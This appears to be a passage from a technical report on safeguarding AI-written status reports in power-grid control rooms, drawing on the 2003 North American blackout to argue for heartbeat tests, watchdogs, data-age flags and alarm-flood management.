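When operators have only minutes to act, a status report should give them a response as well as describe the problem. In the Southwest, the reliability coordinator issued no directives during the 11 minutes, and the grid operators took only limited action. HOPS's staff spent their three and a half minutes discussing what to do. ENTSO-E later recommended that alarm levels leave enough time for a decision and that each level have a predefined response. Engineers should therefore write and check the responses in advance, so that an AI status report can show the right one with the alarm instead of having a language model compose a new one at that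 moment.

In the final seconds before a blackout, only automatic equipment is fast enough to respond, and it has to suit the kind of failure. On 28 April, automatic schemes in Spain and Portugal disconnected customers as frequency fell, but they could not stop a collapse that began with high voltage. EPRI warns that disconnecting demand can sometimes raise the voltage further. ENTSO-E's panel has recommended redesigning the schemes to account for fast voltage changes.

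## Checking that the reporting system is still working

A list of warnings that every report must include doesn't help operators if the program that raises those warnings has stopped. FirstEnergy's alarm processor stalled about 50 minutes before the company lost its first main line on 14 August 2003. The company's operators and computer staff took almost an hour and a half to find out that the alarms had stopped working. An AI that writes status reports could make such a failure harder to notice, because it can keep producing normal-looking text after its source of information has failed.

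### How FirstEnergy lost its alarms

FirstEnergy's EMS, GE's XA/21, had been in service since 1995 and had its last major update in 1998. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm processor started processing an alarm and never finished. New readings kept arriving until they overflowed the program's input buffers, the memory where data wait for processing. From then on, no alarm reached the operators' screens, the printers or the alarm log.

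GE later traced the stall to a race condition, a fault that appears only when two processes act at almost the same moment. A coding error let both write to the same data structure at once, and the corrupted data sent the alarm processor into an endless loop. Ordinary testing often misses such faults because the timing that triggers them may not occur in years of use. FirstEnergy's staff said that the alarm program had failed before, but never in this way. Designers therefore can't count on removing every fault in advance and have to plan for detecting failures when they happen.

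The support staff did receive warnings about other equipment. Some remote terminals in substations stopped between 14:20 and 14:25, and each failure automatically paged the staff. At 14:41 the server that hosted the alarm processor failed too, and its programs transferred automatically to a backup server. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that the alarm processor was still stalled when it was transferred, and that the backup failed 13 minutes later. This kind of backup protects against a computer failure, but not against a fault that is transferred along with the program.

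Both server failures triggered more pages to the support staff. Investigators found no sign that the staff told the operators, who were also overlooking clues such as slow screens and frozen charts. At 15:08 the staff completed a warm restart of the first server, reloading its programs without shutting down the whole system. Diagnostics showed that the computer and all the expected processes were running, so the staff believed they had fixed the problem. But the alarm processor was still frozen, and nobody checked with the operators that alarms had come back.

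At 15:42 a control-room operator told the support staff that the alarms weren't working. FirstEnergy says this was the first they had heard of it. By then all three lines that touched trees were out of service. Staff and operators discussed a cold restart, which shuts the whole system down and starts it again. They decided against it because the operators considered the grid precarious, and a restart would have left them with even fewer working displays for an unknown length of time. In a call with GE late that day, the company learned that only a cold restart would have fixed the fault.

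NERC's analysis shows that better communication would have solved only part of the problem. For the first 40 minutes the support staff had nothing to pass on, because no diagnostic program checked the alarm processor. At 14:54 they knew both servers had failed, but not that the alarms had failed earlier. A phone call then could have alerted the operators 11 minutes before they lost the first main line.

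All this time the EMS went on collecting valid measurements and breaker positions, and only the reporting had stopped. A status report that read breaker positions directly could have listed the main line lost at 15:05. An AI status report should therefore draw its most important warnings both from the alarm log and directly from SCADA. Comparing the two is also a useful check, because a breaker that changes position without raising an alarm suggests that the alarm processor has failed. At 14:27, for example, the Star-South Canton line tripped and reclosed, and FirstEnergy had no alarm or log entry for it.

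### What silence can tell an operator

By NERC's count, the operators took more than 90 minutes to begin to suspect the alarm processor. On a typical day, scores of routine alarms would have printed in that time. The lack of alarms was evidence that the processor had failed, and a short calculation shows how strong that evidence was.

Take 40 alarms in 90 minutes as a cautious reading of "scores". That is a rate λ of 0.444 alarms a minute. If alarms arrive independently of one another, the chance that a working alarm processor stays silent for t minutes is

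P(silence | working) = e^(−λt)

Let p be the chance that the processor had already failed when the silence began. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives

P(dead | silence) = p / [p + (1 − p)e^(−λt)]

The table uses an assumed p of 1 in 1,000. The last column shows how often a timer set to that length would go off while the processor was working normally.

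| Minutes without an alarm | Chance of this if the processor works | Chance that the processor is dead | False triggers of a timer set to this length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2% | 8% | 7 or 8 a day |
| 15 | 0.13% | 44% | One every 30 hours |
| 20 | 0.014% | 88% | One every 11 days |
| 25 | 0.0015% | 99% | One every 15 weeks |

On these assumptions, an operator who noticed the silence at 14:34 should have been fairly sure that the alarms had failed, half an hour before FirstEnergy lost its first main line.

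The weakest assumption is that alarms arrive independently. One storm or switching operation can set off several together. If the same 40 alarms came in bursts of five, there would be only eight bursts in 90 minutes, and a working processor would be silent for any given 20 minutes about 17% of the time. After 20 minutes of silence, the chance that the processor had failed would then be 0.6% instead of 88%. It would take 100 minutes of silence to reach 88%. That would be at 15:54, after the operators had already found out about the failure.

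Alarm rates also change with the hour and the weather. On 14 August the silence was probably more suspicious than the average rate implies, because voltages were sagging and a large generating unit had tripped at 13:31. A utility should set its timer from its own alarm log, by counting how often silences of each length have occurred at that time of day and year while the system was known to be working. The timer also has to count alarms before any other program suppresses the routine ones, because routine alarms are part of the evidence that the system is working.

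### How often control rooms lose their monitoring

Control rooms still lose these systems regularly. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) counts 42 EMS events in North America in 2024, up from 33 in 2023, although the five-year trend was downward. In 27 of the 42, operators completely lost the ability to monitor or control the grid. In ten of the 42, they lost the state estimator or contingency analysis, mostly because of problems in modelling neighbouring grids. None of the 42 caused a loss of generation, transmission lines or supply to customers.

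From 2020 to 2024 the average outage, partial or complete, lasted 77 minutes, close to the 88 minutes between FirstEnergy's last valid alarm and the operator's call to support staff. Software was the main cause, followed by communications and maintenance. External communication providers contributed to only 13 of the 231 reportable events that lasted more than 30 minutes.

NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations 2018 2020* gives an earlier count of 521 EMS events between October 2013 and April 2019. That is about 93 a year, compared with about 46 a year in the later period, but the two counts may not use the same criteria. More recent data are less complete. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* lists three events in NERC's EMS category in the western grid in the last quarter of 2025. American Public Power Association (2026) reported the general finding of NERC's assessment of 2025, published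 in June 2026, that the grid had continued to perform reliably.

We can use these figures to check the failure chance assumed in the silence calculation. NERC puts EMS availability for 2020–2024 at 99.992%, which means about 42 minutes of outage a year, or a 1 in 12,500 chance that a system is down at a given moment. With that value for p, the chance that the alarm processor is dead is 37% after 20 silent minutes and 84% after 25. This value is more than ten times lower than the assumed one, but it delays the same conclusion by only about six minutes, provided that alarms arrive independently.

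The true chance is probably higher than 1 in 12,500. Reporting to this part of NERC's programme is voluntary, and a failure has to be noticed before anyone can report it. A stalled alarm processor on a quiet night might recover at the next scheduled restart and never be counted. The good safety record also needs careful interpretation, because an EMS outage does harm only if the grid gets into trouble at the same time, as it did in Ohio.

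### How an AI report could hide the same failure

An empty alarm list can mean that nothing has happened or that the alarm processor has stopped. A language model asked to summarise the last ten minutes of alarms may write "no significant alarms" in either case. If the processor has stopped, that summary is accurate about the list but could falsely reassure operators about the grid.

FirstEnergy's operators at least had a quiet printer and an unchanging log that might have made them suspicious. An AI report every ten minutes would have filled that silence with about eight reassuring messages between 14:14 and 15:42. Operators who had come to rely on the reports would have had less reason to look at the log.

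Frozen input can be just as misleading. If the feed keeps supplying the 14:14 snapshot, the model can describe it in slightly different words in each report, with a new time of writing. The fresh wording makes the old data look current, whereas a flat line on a chart may eventually look odd.

The query design has the same weakness as the summary design. If an operator asks for new voltage alarms and the database has stopped receiving any, the query correctly returns an empty table. A solver tool can instead fetch an old result. On the day of the blackout, an analyst at MISO repaired the state estimator at about 13:00, forgot to switch its automatic schedule back on and went to lunch. Staff discovered the mistake at about 14:40. Until then, a tool that fetched the latest stored solution could have described the grid as it was before the generating unit was lost at 13:31.

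Telling the model to watch for missing data helps little, because a quiet grid and a failed alarm processor can produce identical input. The model needs information from outside the alarm list. An ordinary program should check every source before the model runs and give the model the result along with the data, for example "0 alarms; alarm processor last passed a test at 14:10". If a source fails its check, the program should not call the model for that part of the report. The words "no alarms" should come only from a fixed template, and only after a successful test.

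### Checks that would have found the fault earlier

The table gives estimates of when each check would have revealed that FirstEnergy's alarm processor had failed, if it had worked as intended. The time for the breaker comparison assumes that SCADA detected the brief opening of the Star-South Canton line at 14:27.

| Check | Earliest warning | Compared with the loss of the first main line at 15:05 |
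|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat test every five minutes | About 14:20 | 45 minutes before |
| Comparison of breaker changes with alarms | About 14:28 | 37 minutes before |
| Silence timer set to 20 minutes | 14:34 | 31 minutes before |
| Functional test after the switch to the backup server | Soon after 14:41 | Just over 20 minutes before |
| Functional test after the restart | 15:08 | 3 minutes after |
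| What happened: an operator told support staff | 15:42 | 37 minutes after |

A heartbeat test sends a known signal through the entire reporting chain at fixed intervals. For example, a utility can reserve a test measurement in a substation's remote terminal unit and give it a new number every five minutes, always above its alarm limit. The number has to travel through SCADA, trigger the alarm processor, enter the alarm log, reach the model's input and appear in the final text. Because the number changes each time, a frozen feed or an old report would fail the test. Checking for the number at each stage shows where the chain has broken. If it reaches SCADA but not the alarm log, the alarm processor has probably failed.

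A watchdog is a separate device or program that waits for this signal and raises a warning if it doesn't arrive in time. North American rules now require a monitor for the alarm processor, and an AI report needs one that also covers the rest of the reporting chain. The watchdog shouldn't contain a language model, since it only has to compare one number with its expected value.

Testing a reporting program on an input whose correct result is already known shows whether it can do its job. Asking the program whether it is healthy proves much less. FirstEnergy's restart diagnostics confirmed that processes were running, but that is also true of a program stuck in an endless loop. An AI service may answer "ready" when its link to the alarm log is broken. If an operator asks the model whether its data are arriving, it can answer confidently even if it has no way to check.

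The watchdog must also check what reaches the operator's screen and keep time independently of the system it monitors. NERC describes cases in which the EMS ran at one control centre while the operators worked at another. The operators lost their view of the grid when a private network link failed, its licence expired or a firewall caused problems. A watchdog beside the servers might have found nothing wrong. In another case, staff replaced a failed satellite clock and set up the time service incorrectly, which caused a complete loss of monitoring and control. A watchdog using the same clock could have failed too.

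Watchdogs can also fail, so the safest arrangement is for the screen to display the AI report only while the watchdog keeps renewing its permission. If the watchdog stops, the report disappears. Staff should also withhold a heartbeat from time to time and confirm that the warning appears, because they would otherwise not notice a watchdog stuck on "pass".

A heartbeat proves only that one path worked at one moment. The test signal could arrive from one substation while the link to the next is down. Rotating the test through 200 substations at five-minute intervals would take almost 17 hours, so each link still needs a simpler check. A successful test also doesn't prove that the model will pass on a real warning, particularly if it has instructions to always repeat the test number. Test signals need clear labels so that nobody acts on them, and engineers must keep them out of the state estimator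 and any automatic controls.

The model may also drop the test number by accident. If it does so in one report in 1,000, a test every five minutes would produce a false failure about every three and a half days. Requiring two failures in a row would remove most of these but delay detection by another five minutes. Single omissions are still worth recording, because a model that sometimes drops the test number may also drop a real warning. This is another reason to send must-carry warnings to the screen by a route that does not depend on the model.

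A silence timer is cheaper and needs no equipment in the field, but the false triggers calculated above would soon annoy operators. It would work better if it started an extra heartbeat test. The test is so easy to run that even an 8% chance that reporting has failed justifies running one after ten silent minutes, and the operator needs to be told only if the test fails.

After any restart, switch to a backup, or change of model or its instructions, staff should trigger a test alarm and ask an operator to confirm that it appeared and sounded. A backup should start the alarm processor afresh, because copying the failed processor's working state can copy the fault.

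After a successful restart, an alarm system can still miss breakers that changed position while it was down, because some status alarms go off only when a breaker has changed position since the last scan. If FirstEnergy's alarm processor had started working again at 15:08 and taken the current positions as its starting point, it might never have raised an alarm for the line that tripped three minutes earlier. The restart procedure therefore has to compare every main breaker's current position with its position before the failure and report the differences.

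### What to show when there is no report

When a check fails, the AI report should give way to a fixed screen that engineers wrote in advance. Ordinary software can fill in the times and the list of working sources. For FirstEnergy at 14:20 it could have read:

> NO STATUS REPORT AVAILABLE. The alarm processor has failed its test. The last confirmed alarm came at 14:14. Measurements and breaker positions are still arriving. The absence of alarms does not mean the grid is normal. Check all 345-kV lines on the main-line display now and every five minutes. Tell the reliability coordinator.

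The operators and the support staff should get the same message simultaneously. FirstEnergy's automatic pages went only to the support staff, so the operators depended on someone deciding to call them.

The screen helps only if it directs people to useful displays. NERC found that once FirstEnergy's alarms failed, the company had no effective alternative for seeing the overall state of its grid, such as a wall map showing which lines were in service. A utility that installs an AI report should therefore keep a simple overview fed directly by SCADA, and its operators should practise working from that overview.

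The replacement screen can also cover too much. If the model fails but the alarm processor still works, operators need the ordinary alarm list, and a full-screen warning that hid it would make matters worse. If only one region's data are missing, the report can continue for the others, with a fixed notice in place of the missing part. Must-carry warnings that still arrive should stay visible in both cases.

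The support staff also need to be able to decide on a restart without a discussion in the middle of an emergency. FirstEnergy's operators rejected a cold restart partly because they worried about how long it would take. A utility can time a restart in advance, record which displays would go dark and decide who will watch the grid in the meantime. FirstEnergy's best time to restart would have been soon after 14:20, when all the main lines around Cleveland and Akron were still in service.

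## Showing how old and how reliable the data are

A reporting chain can pass every heartbeat test while carrying stale data, which are values that a program still displays or uses after the grid has changed. On 14 August 2003, stale data affected the control rooms of FirstEnergy and its reliability coordinator, MISO. An AI status report would inherit such values from the systems that feed it, and could remove the few marks that show their age when it turns them into sentences.

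### Stale displays on the day of the blackout

Strip charts in FirstEnergy's control room recorded demand and the loading of important transmission lines on moving paper. The EMS controlled most of the pens. From 14:54, when both EMS servers were down, the paper kept scrolling but those pens stayed at the last valid measurement and drew straight lines. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found no sign that any operator noticed. A few charts connected directly to instruments kept working, but they mainly showed frequency, which reveals little about individual transmission lines.

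Losing the servers also slowed the operators' screens, which normally refreshed every one to three seconds but could now take as long as 59. Many screens opened from within other screens, so checking five of them might have taken almost five minutes. The screens were probably at their slowest when FirstEnergy lost its first main line at 15:05. Operators can at least tell from a slow screen that something is wrong with the computer, but they can mistake a flat line on a chart for steady demand.

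A 230-kV line belonging to the utility Cinergy had gone out of service, but MISO had not yet linked the line's status to its state estimator, which still modelled the line as connected. This mismatch caused the estimator to fail at 12:15. An analyst corrected the line's status by 13:00 but left the automatic schedule off until about 14:40.

When staff switched the schedule back on, the estimator failed again. The Stuart-Atlanta 345-kV line in southern Ohio had tripped at 14:02, and its status wasn't linked to the estimator either, partly because the line was in the area of the neighbouring coordinator, PJM. At 15:09 an engineer told the MISO operator that this line seemed to be the problem. The operator replied, wrongly, that it was in service. The engineer spent the next 20 minutes trying to get a solution with the line still in the model, until the operator called PJM and learned that it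 had tripped. Contingency analysis ran successfully at 15:41, the same minute FirstEnergy lost its third main line. Both programs were back in full automatic service at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

According to the Task Force's simulations, the loss of the Stuart-Atlanta line did not significantly affect flows or voltages in FirstEnergy's area. The loss contributed to the blackout only because a model showed the wrong status for the line.

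MISO also had a flowgate monitoring tool. A flowgate is a line or small group of lines that coordinators watch for overloads, and the tool estimated how much power each flowgate would carry if another line failed. It took its list of outages from the System Data Exchange, a database that no rule required companies to update in real time, and some companies reported outages there only once a day. NERC counts MISO's reliance on this database for real-time monitoring among the causes of the blackout. With correct outage data, the tool would have shown from 15:10 that losing the Hanna-Juniper line would overload the Star-Juniper line. When MISO called FirstEnergy about this risk at 15:36, it did not yet know that the Hanna-Juniper line had tripped four minutes earlier.

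The Task Force judged the tool more favorably, saying that it worked "with reasonable accuracy" and prompted the call. Both accounts could be right, since a tool can be accurate for most lines and wrong about the one that matters. A warning at 15:10 would have given MISO a reason to call FirstEnergy 22 minutes before the Hanna-Juniper line touched a tree. The tree would still have been there, but discussing the overload might have revealed the line that FirstEnergy had already lost.

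### How a missing outage produces a false all-clear

Suppose three identical lines, A, B and C, each carry 300 MW to a city and have a rating of 500 MW. If one fails, the other two carry 450 MW each, so the grid is N-1 secure.

Now suppose that line A has already tripped, but the model still shows it in service:

| | Stale model | Actual grid |
|---|---|---|
| Lines in service | A, B and C | B and C |
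| Flow on each line in service | 300 MW | 450 MW |
| Flow on line C if line B fails | 450 MW | 900 MW |
| Result for a 500-MW rating | N-1 secure | Not N-1 secure |

Lines B and C are both within their ratings, so no limit alarm sounds. The contingency analysis gives the result "N-1 secure", which is correct for a grid with three lines, but the real grid has only two.

Live measurements don't fully solve the problem. Many monitoring tools estimate the effect of a failure with a line outage distribution factor, the share of a failed line's flow that moves to another line:

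flow on C after losing B = F_C + d × F_B

F_B and F_C are the present flows on lines B and C, and d is the factor. With three lines in service, d is 0.5, because lines A and C split the flow from B. With line A out, d is 1. A tool that had live flows but an old list of outages would calculate 450 + 0.5 × 450 = 675 MW instead of the correct 900 MW. It would still warn that the flow exceeded the 500 MW rating, but it would understate the overload. If the rating were 700 MW, it would give no warning. NERC similarly describes the fault in MISO's flowgate tool as a lack of distribution factors that matched the grid's current layout.

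### How a state estimator detects the conflict

A state estimator has a built-in check for such errors. After fitting its model, it examines the residuals, which are the differences between each measurement and the value the model predicts.

In the three-line example, suppose each line has a meter with a typical error of 10 MW. With line A out of service, the meters read 0, 450 and 450 MW. The stale model contains three identical lines in parallel, so it has to predict the same flow on each. The best fit is the average, 300 MW, which leaves residuals of −300, 150 and 150 MW. The sum J that the estimator minimises is then

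J = (300² + 150² + 150²) / 10² = 1,350

In this example, ordinary meter errors would push J above about 6 only one time in 20, so a value of 1,350 means something in the model or the data is wrong. If an engineer marks line A as out of service, the model fits the readings exactly and J falls to zero.

The rejected solution puts 300 MW on each line, as the stale model did, and a contingency analysis that started from it would again find the grid N-1 secure. Only the large error distinguishes this result from a valid finding that the grid is secure, so a report that includes the flows but not the error omits the warning.

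Estimators often run a further test to find individual bad measurements. It divides each residual by its expected size and removes the reading with the largest ratio, typically if that ratio is above 3. Line A's reading of zero has a ratio of about 37, so the estimator would discard it even though it is correct. The remaining readings would then fit perfectly, and the model would show 450 MW flowing on a line that is out of service. *Real-time Assessments* (Calhoun and Thiry, 2021) lists questions for control rooms, including how staff tell a data problem from a model problem. A status report can help by listing the readings that the estimator rejected, particularly zero flow on a line that the model shows in service.

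Real state estimators solve nonlinear equations, so they adjust their voltage estimates repeatedly until the changes become negligible. If the measurements contradict the model badly enough, the changes may never get that small, and the program stops without a solution. Engineers call this a failure to converge.

A state estimator's failure is evidence that the model and the grid no longer match, though an operator may see it as a computer fault. At MISO, staff investigated the estimator's two failures and found two outages missing from the model. They would have found the second one faster if a rule had required them to call the line's owner when the estimator failed. A call to PJM at 15:09 would have saved 20 minutes.

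A report must also withhold any result that depends on a failed solution. The Task Force notes that MISO's contingency analysis showed several hundred violations around 15:00, including some on FirstEnergy's grid. According to the Task Force's timeline, the estimator had no valid solution then, so those results probably had no sound basis. Operators would have struggled to pick out a real problem from such a list.

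Residuals can't detect stale data when the old values agree with one another. If all three meters had frozen before line A tripped, they would still read 300 MW each and the stale model would fit them perfectly. The reporting system therefore has to check the age of the data separately.

### Why a language model needs outside checks

A language model has no built-in equivalent of a residual test or a failure to converge. It may flag that a line in service has zero flow, but nothing forces it to check the readings against the physics of the grid or to stop when they conflict, so it will normally produce an answer anyway.

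In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) tested an assistant connected to a simulation of the Greek transmission grid. Ordinary software checked what passed between the language model and the operator. When they removed this layer and asked about periods without data, the model gave invented values in all 30 runs. With the layer in place, 47 of 50 such runs produced the intended missing-data notice. In the other three, the model replied that the data were unavailable without having tried to retrieve them. A more capable model might report missing data more often than this small one did, but a control room needs a check that doesn't depend on the model doing so.

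If the software has received fewer than half the expected number of distinct readings for a period, it replaces the answer with a fixed notice. It also records missing measurements as missing, not as zeros. If a simulation fails to converge, the software reports the assessment as unavailable, because "zero violations" would wrongly suggest that the grid had passed. These checks and the layer's other safeguards take 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, too little delay to justify leaving them out.

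The layer also attaches a unit, time and source to every number in its list of results. A number with a correct source may still describe the grid poorly. For example, the simulation spreads the country's measured demand equally over 20 points, but real demand is less evenly distributed, so a simulated line flow could differ a good deal from the flow on the actual line.

### Data-quality flags and how prose loses them

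Control systems can already attach a data-quality flag to a value to show whether it is measured, estimated, typed in by hand, held over or suspect. Flags can start in the substation. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2020) standard gives each value a general validity code, a more detailed reason if the value is not good, and a source.

Control centres exchange measurements through the Inter-Control Center Communications Protocol (ICCP), a standard that has its own flags. The handbook of ERCOT (2025), the Texas grid operator, defines four validity codes for measured values. The last column shows how a status report could express each code.

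| Code | When the sender uses it | Number sent with it | Wording in a status report |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID | The value is trustworthy | Present value | "450 MW" |
| HELD | Staff have taken the measurement out of the automatic scan | Last good value, or one typed in by an operator | "450 MW, not updating since 14:02" or "450 MW, entered by hand" |
| SUSPECT | No new value has arrived in time, or the owner doubts it | Last good value | "No reliable reading; last good value 450 MW at 14:02" |
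| NOT_VALID | The equipment could not read or convert the value, or no value has ever arrived | Last good value, or a preset default | "No usable reading" |

All four codes come with an ordinary-looking number. If a program copies only the numbers into the language model's input, the input doesn't show whether a reading is live or stopped updating an hour ago.

A separate code gives the source of the value: telemetered (measured in the field), calculated, estimated or manual. When ERCOT converts the codes for its own SCADA system, HELD and SUSPECT readings from the field both become OLD, so the code no longer shows whether somebody removed the measurement on purpose or a link failed. A value typed in by hand becomes neither OLD nor BAD. Only an additional mark shows that it replaced a measurement, so a reporting tool that checked only for OLD and BAD would treat it as a normal reading.

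Hand-entered values can be little more than informed guesses. When a company's faulty data prevent the state estimator from finding a valid solution, ERCOT's operating rules (2026) give the company ten minutes to deal with the problem. After that, the company and ERCOT agree verbally on the best assumed value, and the company enters it by hand. This keeps the estimator running, but the assumed value may stay in use for days. Because people choose the value for its plausibility, a good fit with the model is weak evidence that either is right.

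Flags can also be wrong or ambiguous. ERCOT's handbook makes an exception for systems that label all values as telemetered, even those an operator always types in. Oracle's *Understanding SCADA Measurements* describes control-room software in which a capital H means a value has reached its high limit, while a small h can mean it is held. A program that converted all text to capitals before the language model read it would make an old value look like a limit alarm.

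iTeh Standards' *EN 62361-2:2013* (2013) describes a standard that maps the codes of several systems onto one another and records the detail lost in each conversion. Anyone building an AI status report needs a similar record for their own system, and it should include the last conversion, from flags to prose.

Turning data into a written answer can easily remove any sign of how old or reliable the data are. *Large Language Model Assisted Operational Monitoring for Battery Energy Storage System* (Akhtar, Rafy and Srivastava, 2026) describes a tool that answers questions about batteries on a local power network. Its database has fields for communication delay, suspected anomalies and overall confidence in the data, and the tool is designed to use them to qualify the readings. However, none of the four sample answers in the paper gives the age of the data or a confidence level. One answer recommends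 retuning the battery's controls and suggests only in its last clause checking whether the measurements use the right units.

The tool's summary labels cannot replace flags. In two answers, the tool labels the condition at one point on the network "vulnerable". In a third, it names the same point as the worst affected, with the same voltage deviation, but labels the overall condition "stable". The tool analysed completed simulation runs, so the age of the data mattered less than it would in a control room. Anyone adapting it for live use would still have to add the missing information to the text.

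### Rules for age and completeness

FERC, the US energy regulator, has considered standards that require operators to receive an indication of the quality of the information their tools provide. For an AI status report, that indication has to include numbers that an ordinary program can check before the model writes anything.

**Every claim should have a time and a source.** The time should be when the equipment took the measurement, not when the model wrote the sentence. All the readings in a statement should come from the same snapshot of the grid. Suppose lines A, B and C on a route each carry 300 MW, then A trips and B and C rise to 450 MW each. A program that reads A just before the trip and B and C just after it will get a total of 1,200 MW, although the route never carried more than 900 MW.

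The report should measure a value's age from the last time the system confirmed it. ICCP can be set to send values only when they change, so there may have been no update on a breaker since it closed in March. Its reported position may still be correct, but the report needs a recent scan or a successful link test to support it.

**Each statement should give the age of the oldest input it depends on.** An average hides a single stale reading. If 999 readings are four seconds old and one is 90 minutes old, the average age is about nine seconds. MISO's information about the Stuart-Atlanta line was 67 minutes out of date when the operator said the line was in service. Some minor meter on a large grid will nearly always be broken, so the age should cover only the inputs behind each statement, and the report should list long-standing faults separately.

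A status report should give **the share of expected measurements received** and name any important ones that are missing. A report with 1,999 of 2,000 measurements is 99.95% complete, but the missing one may be the breaker position of line A. The 50% threshold that Mylonas and colleagues use is too low even for some historical questions. For example, if a random 55% of the readings have arrived, there is a 45% chance that the highest one is missing, although a neighbouring reading may be close to it.

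**Data flags should appear in the report's text.** A program should add the wording for each flag, and the model should not be able to change it. A calculated value must also show any problems in its inputs, because the total of four line flows is suspect if any one of them is.

**Status reports should show no summary beyond set thresholds.** Existing practice offers some guidance. AEMO (2023), the Australian market operator, counts the loss of good-quality data from some communication facilities as an outage after three minutes, with exceptions for certain shorter or planned interruptions. ERCOT allows 10 minutes before using an assumed value. Calhoun and Thiry give 10 or 15 minutes as examples of the point at which a control room should start its backup method of assessing the grid.

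These limits would be a reasonable starting point, to be adjusted to each utility's equipment:

| Statement | Conditions for publishing it | What to show otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Flow or voltage on main equipment | VALID reading from the last minute | Last value, with its time and flag |
| "All main lines are in service" | Every line's position confirmed in the last minute | Names of the lines whose position is unknown |
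| "N-1 secure" | Valid estimator solution and contingency analysis from the last ten minutes, and no change in main equipment since | "N-1 security not known", with an alarm |
| Summary of an area | 95% of expected measurements and all main breaker positions | Fixed notice, with any must-carry warnings still visible |

Any change in a main line, transformer or generator should immediately cancel the N-1 statement, because its age alone does not show whether it still holds. A contingency analysis from two minutes ago is already out of date if a line tripped one minute ago. In 2003 operators had 30 minutes to make the grid N-1 secure again after a loss, so a report that left the old result up for ten minutes would have used a third of that time.

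Strict thresholds can leave a report blank too often. Suppose a report depends on 40 measurements, each available 99.9% of the time, and their failures are independent. All 40 would be available about 96% of the time (0.999⁴⁰), so a report that required every one would be blank for almost an hour a day. With 400 measurements, it would be blank a third of the time, and operators would soon stop looking at it. The program should therefore withhold only the statements affected by missing data and show the rest.

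Too many caveats can cause the same problem. If every number is labelled "measured four seconds ago, valid", readers will start to skip the labels. A line at the top such as "All readings are less than ten seconds old unless marked" can cover the normal case, so that a mark in the text stands out.

### One set of readings, two summaries

The readings below return to the three lines with 500-MW ratings. The time is 15:10.

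| Item | Value | Source and flag | Last confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line A, flow | 300 MW | Telemetered, SUSPECT | 14:02 |
| Line A, breakers | Closed | Manual, HELD | 13:40 |
| Line B, flow | 450 MW | Telemetered, VALID | 15:10 |
| Line C, flow | 450 MW | Telemetered, VALID | 15:10 |
| Power arriving in the city | 900 MW | Telemetered, VALID | 15:10 |
| Contingency analysis | No violations | Calculated | 14:00 |

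A bad summary could read:

> All three lines are in service and within their ratings. Line A is carrying 300 MW, and lines B and C are carrying 450 MW each. Contingency analysis shows no violations, so the grid is N-1 secure.

Every number in it appears in the table, so a check for invented figures would find nothing wrong. But the three flows add up to 1,200 MW, while only 900 MW is arriving in the city. An ordinary program can compare these figures before the model starts to write, much as a state estimator checks its residuals.

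A good summary would put the doubt first:

> N-1 SECURITY IS NOT KNOWN. Line A is probably out of service. Its last good flow reading is 68 minutes old, and an operator entered its breaker position by hand at 13:40. Lines B and C are carrying 450 MW each, which accounts for all the power arriving in the city (measured at 15:10). If line A is out, losing line B or C would put about 900 MW on the other, which is rated for 500 MW. The last contingency analysis ran at 14:00. Three of five measurements are current. The substation can confirm line A's breaker position by phone.

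The figure of 900 MW after another failure must come from a calculation program, and the instruction to call the substation must come from a response that engineers have approved in advance. If the substation replies that line A is in service after all, the operator has lost a minute or two and learned that at least one meter is wrong.

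## Shortening an alarm flood without losing the important alarms

An operator with current, correctly flagged data can still miss a lost line if its alarm arrives among hundreds of others. The developers of SEA-IT, the alarm tool at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, cited such floods as one reason for building it. A language model should be the last step in shortening a list of alarms, because simpler methods remove most of the excess and engineers can check exactly what those methods leave out.

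### What counts as an alarm flood

The usual definitions of an alarm flood come from refineries and chemical plants. On 24 July 1994 an explosion and fires hit the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. According to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the displays gave operators no overview of the process, and too many alarms made their response less effective.

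Five years later EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, published the first edition of its alarm guide, Publication 191. The International Society of Automation (ISA) considered the guide when it wrote its own standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009, and the IEC based an international standard, IEC 62682, on ISA-18.2, according to Control Engineering's *Implementing Alarm Management per the ANSI/ISA-18.2 Standard*. The guide's fourth edition (EEMUA, 2024) uses the alarm-system lifecycle from IEC 62682.

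Under these standards, an alarm is a signal to the operator of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that needs a timely response. *Improvements in Transmission Control Center Alarm Management Practices* (Bhatt, Patel and colleagues, 2017) applies this definition to power grids and takes "timely" to mean anything from immediately to within 30 minutes. Much of what an EMS puts on its alarm list does not meet that definition.

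A flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage. IChemE's *Lead process safety metrics*, which draws on ISA-18.2 and the EEMUA guide, gives the example of more than ten alarms in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Because the two thresholds differ, a rate that hovers around ten counts as one flood rather than several. Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers*, which collects targets from all three documents, lists an average of one or two alarms per ten minutes and less than 1% of the time in flood.

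Ten alarms in ten minutes is close to the most an operator can handle. According to the trade magazine *Chemical Engineering*, that rate is possible only for short periods, and only if the alarms are simple. exida's *SILAlarm v2.10 alarm flood suppression* reproduces figures from another industrial standard that put a trained person's chance of failure at 1% or less without stress, but at 50% to 100% under stress. Those ranges are too wide to use in a calculation, and exida has a commercial interest because it sells flood-suppression software. Still, the figures are a reason not to rely on an operator to pick out the right line in a fast-moving list.

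Grid operators may not be able to meet the 1% target in a bad storm, because they can't shut down the grid the way a refinery can shut down a unit. But they can't read alarms any faster than refinery operators can.

### Alarm rates in grid control rooms

FirstEnergy's operators had no working alarms on the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, but by 2016 they had too many. Bhatt and colleagues analysed 181 days of alarms at one of the company's switching desks and found that the desk was in alarm flood 26.3% of the time. On the busiest day, it received 6,467 alarms, an average of 45 every ten minutes.

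The FirstEnergy team gives the daily average as 786, but its total of 275,565 alarms works out at about 1,520 a day. The lower figure may leave out return-to-normal messages, which made up almost half the total. Two points on the network produced about a fifth of all alarms. The team concluded that it was asking operators to decide which alarms to ignore.

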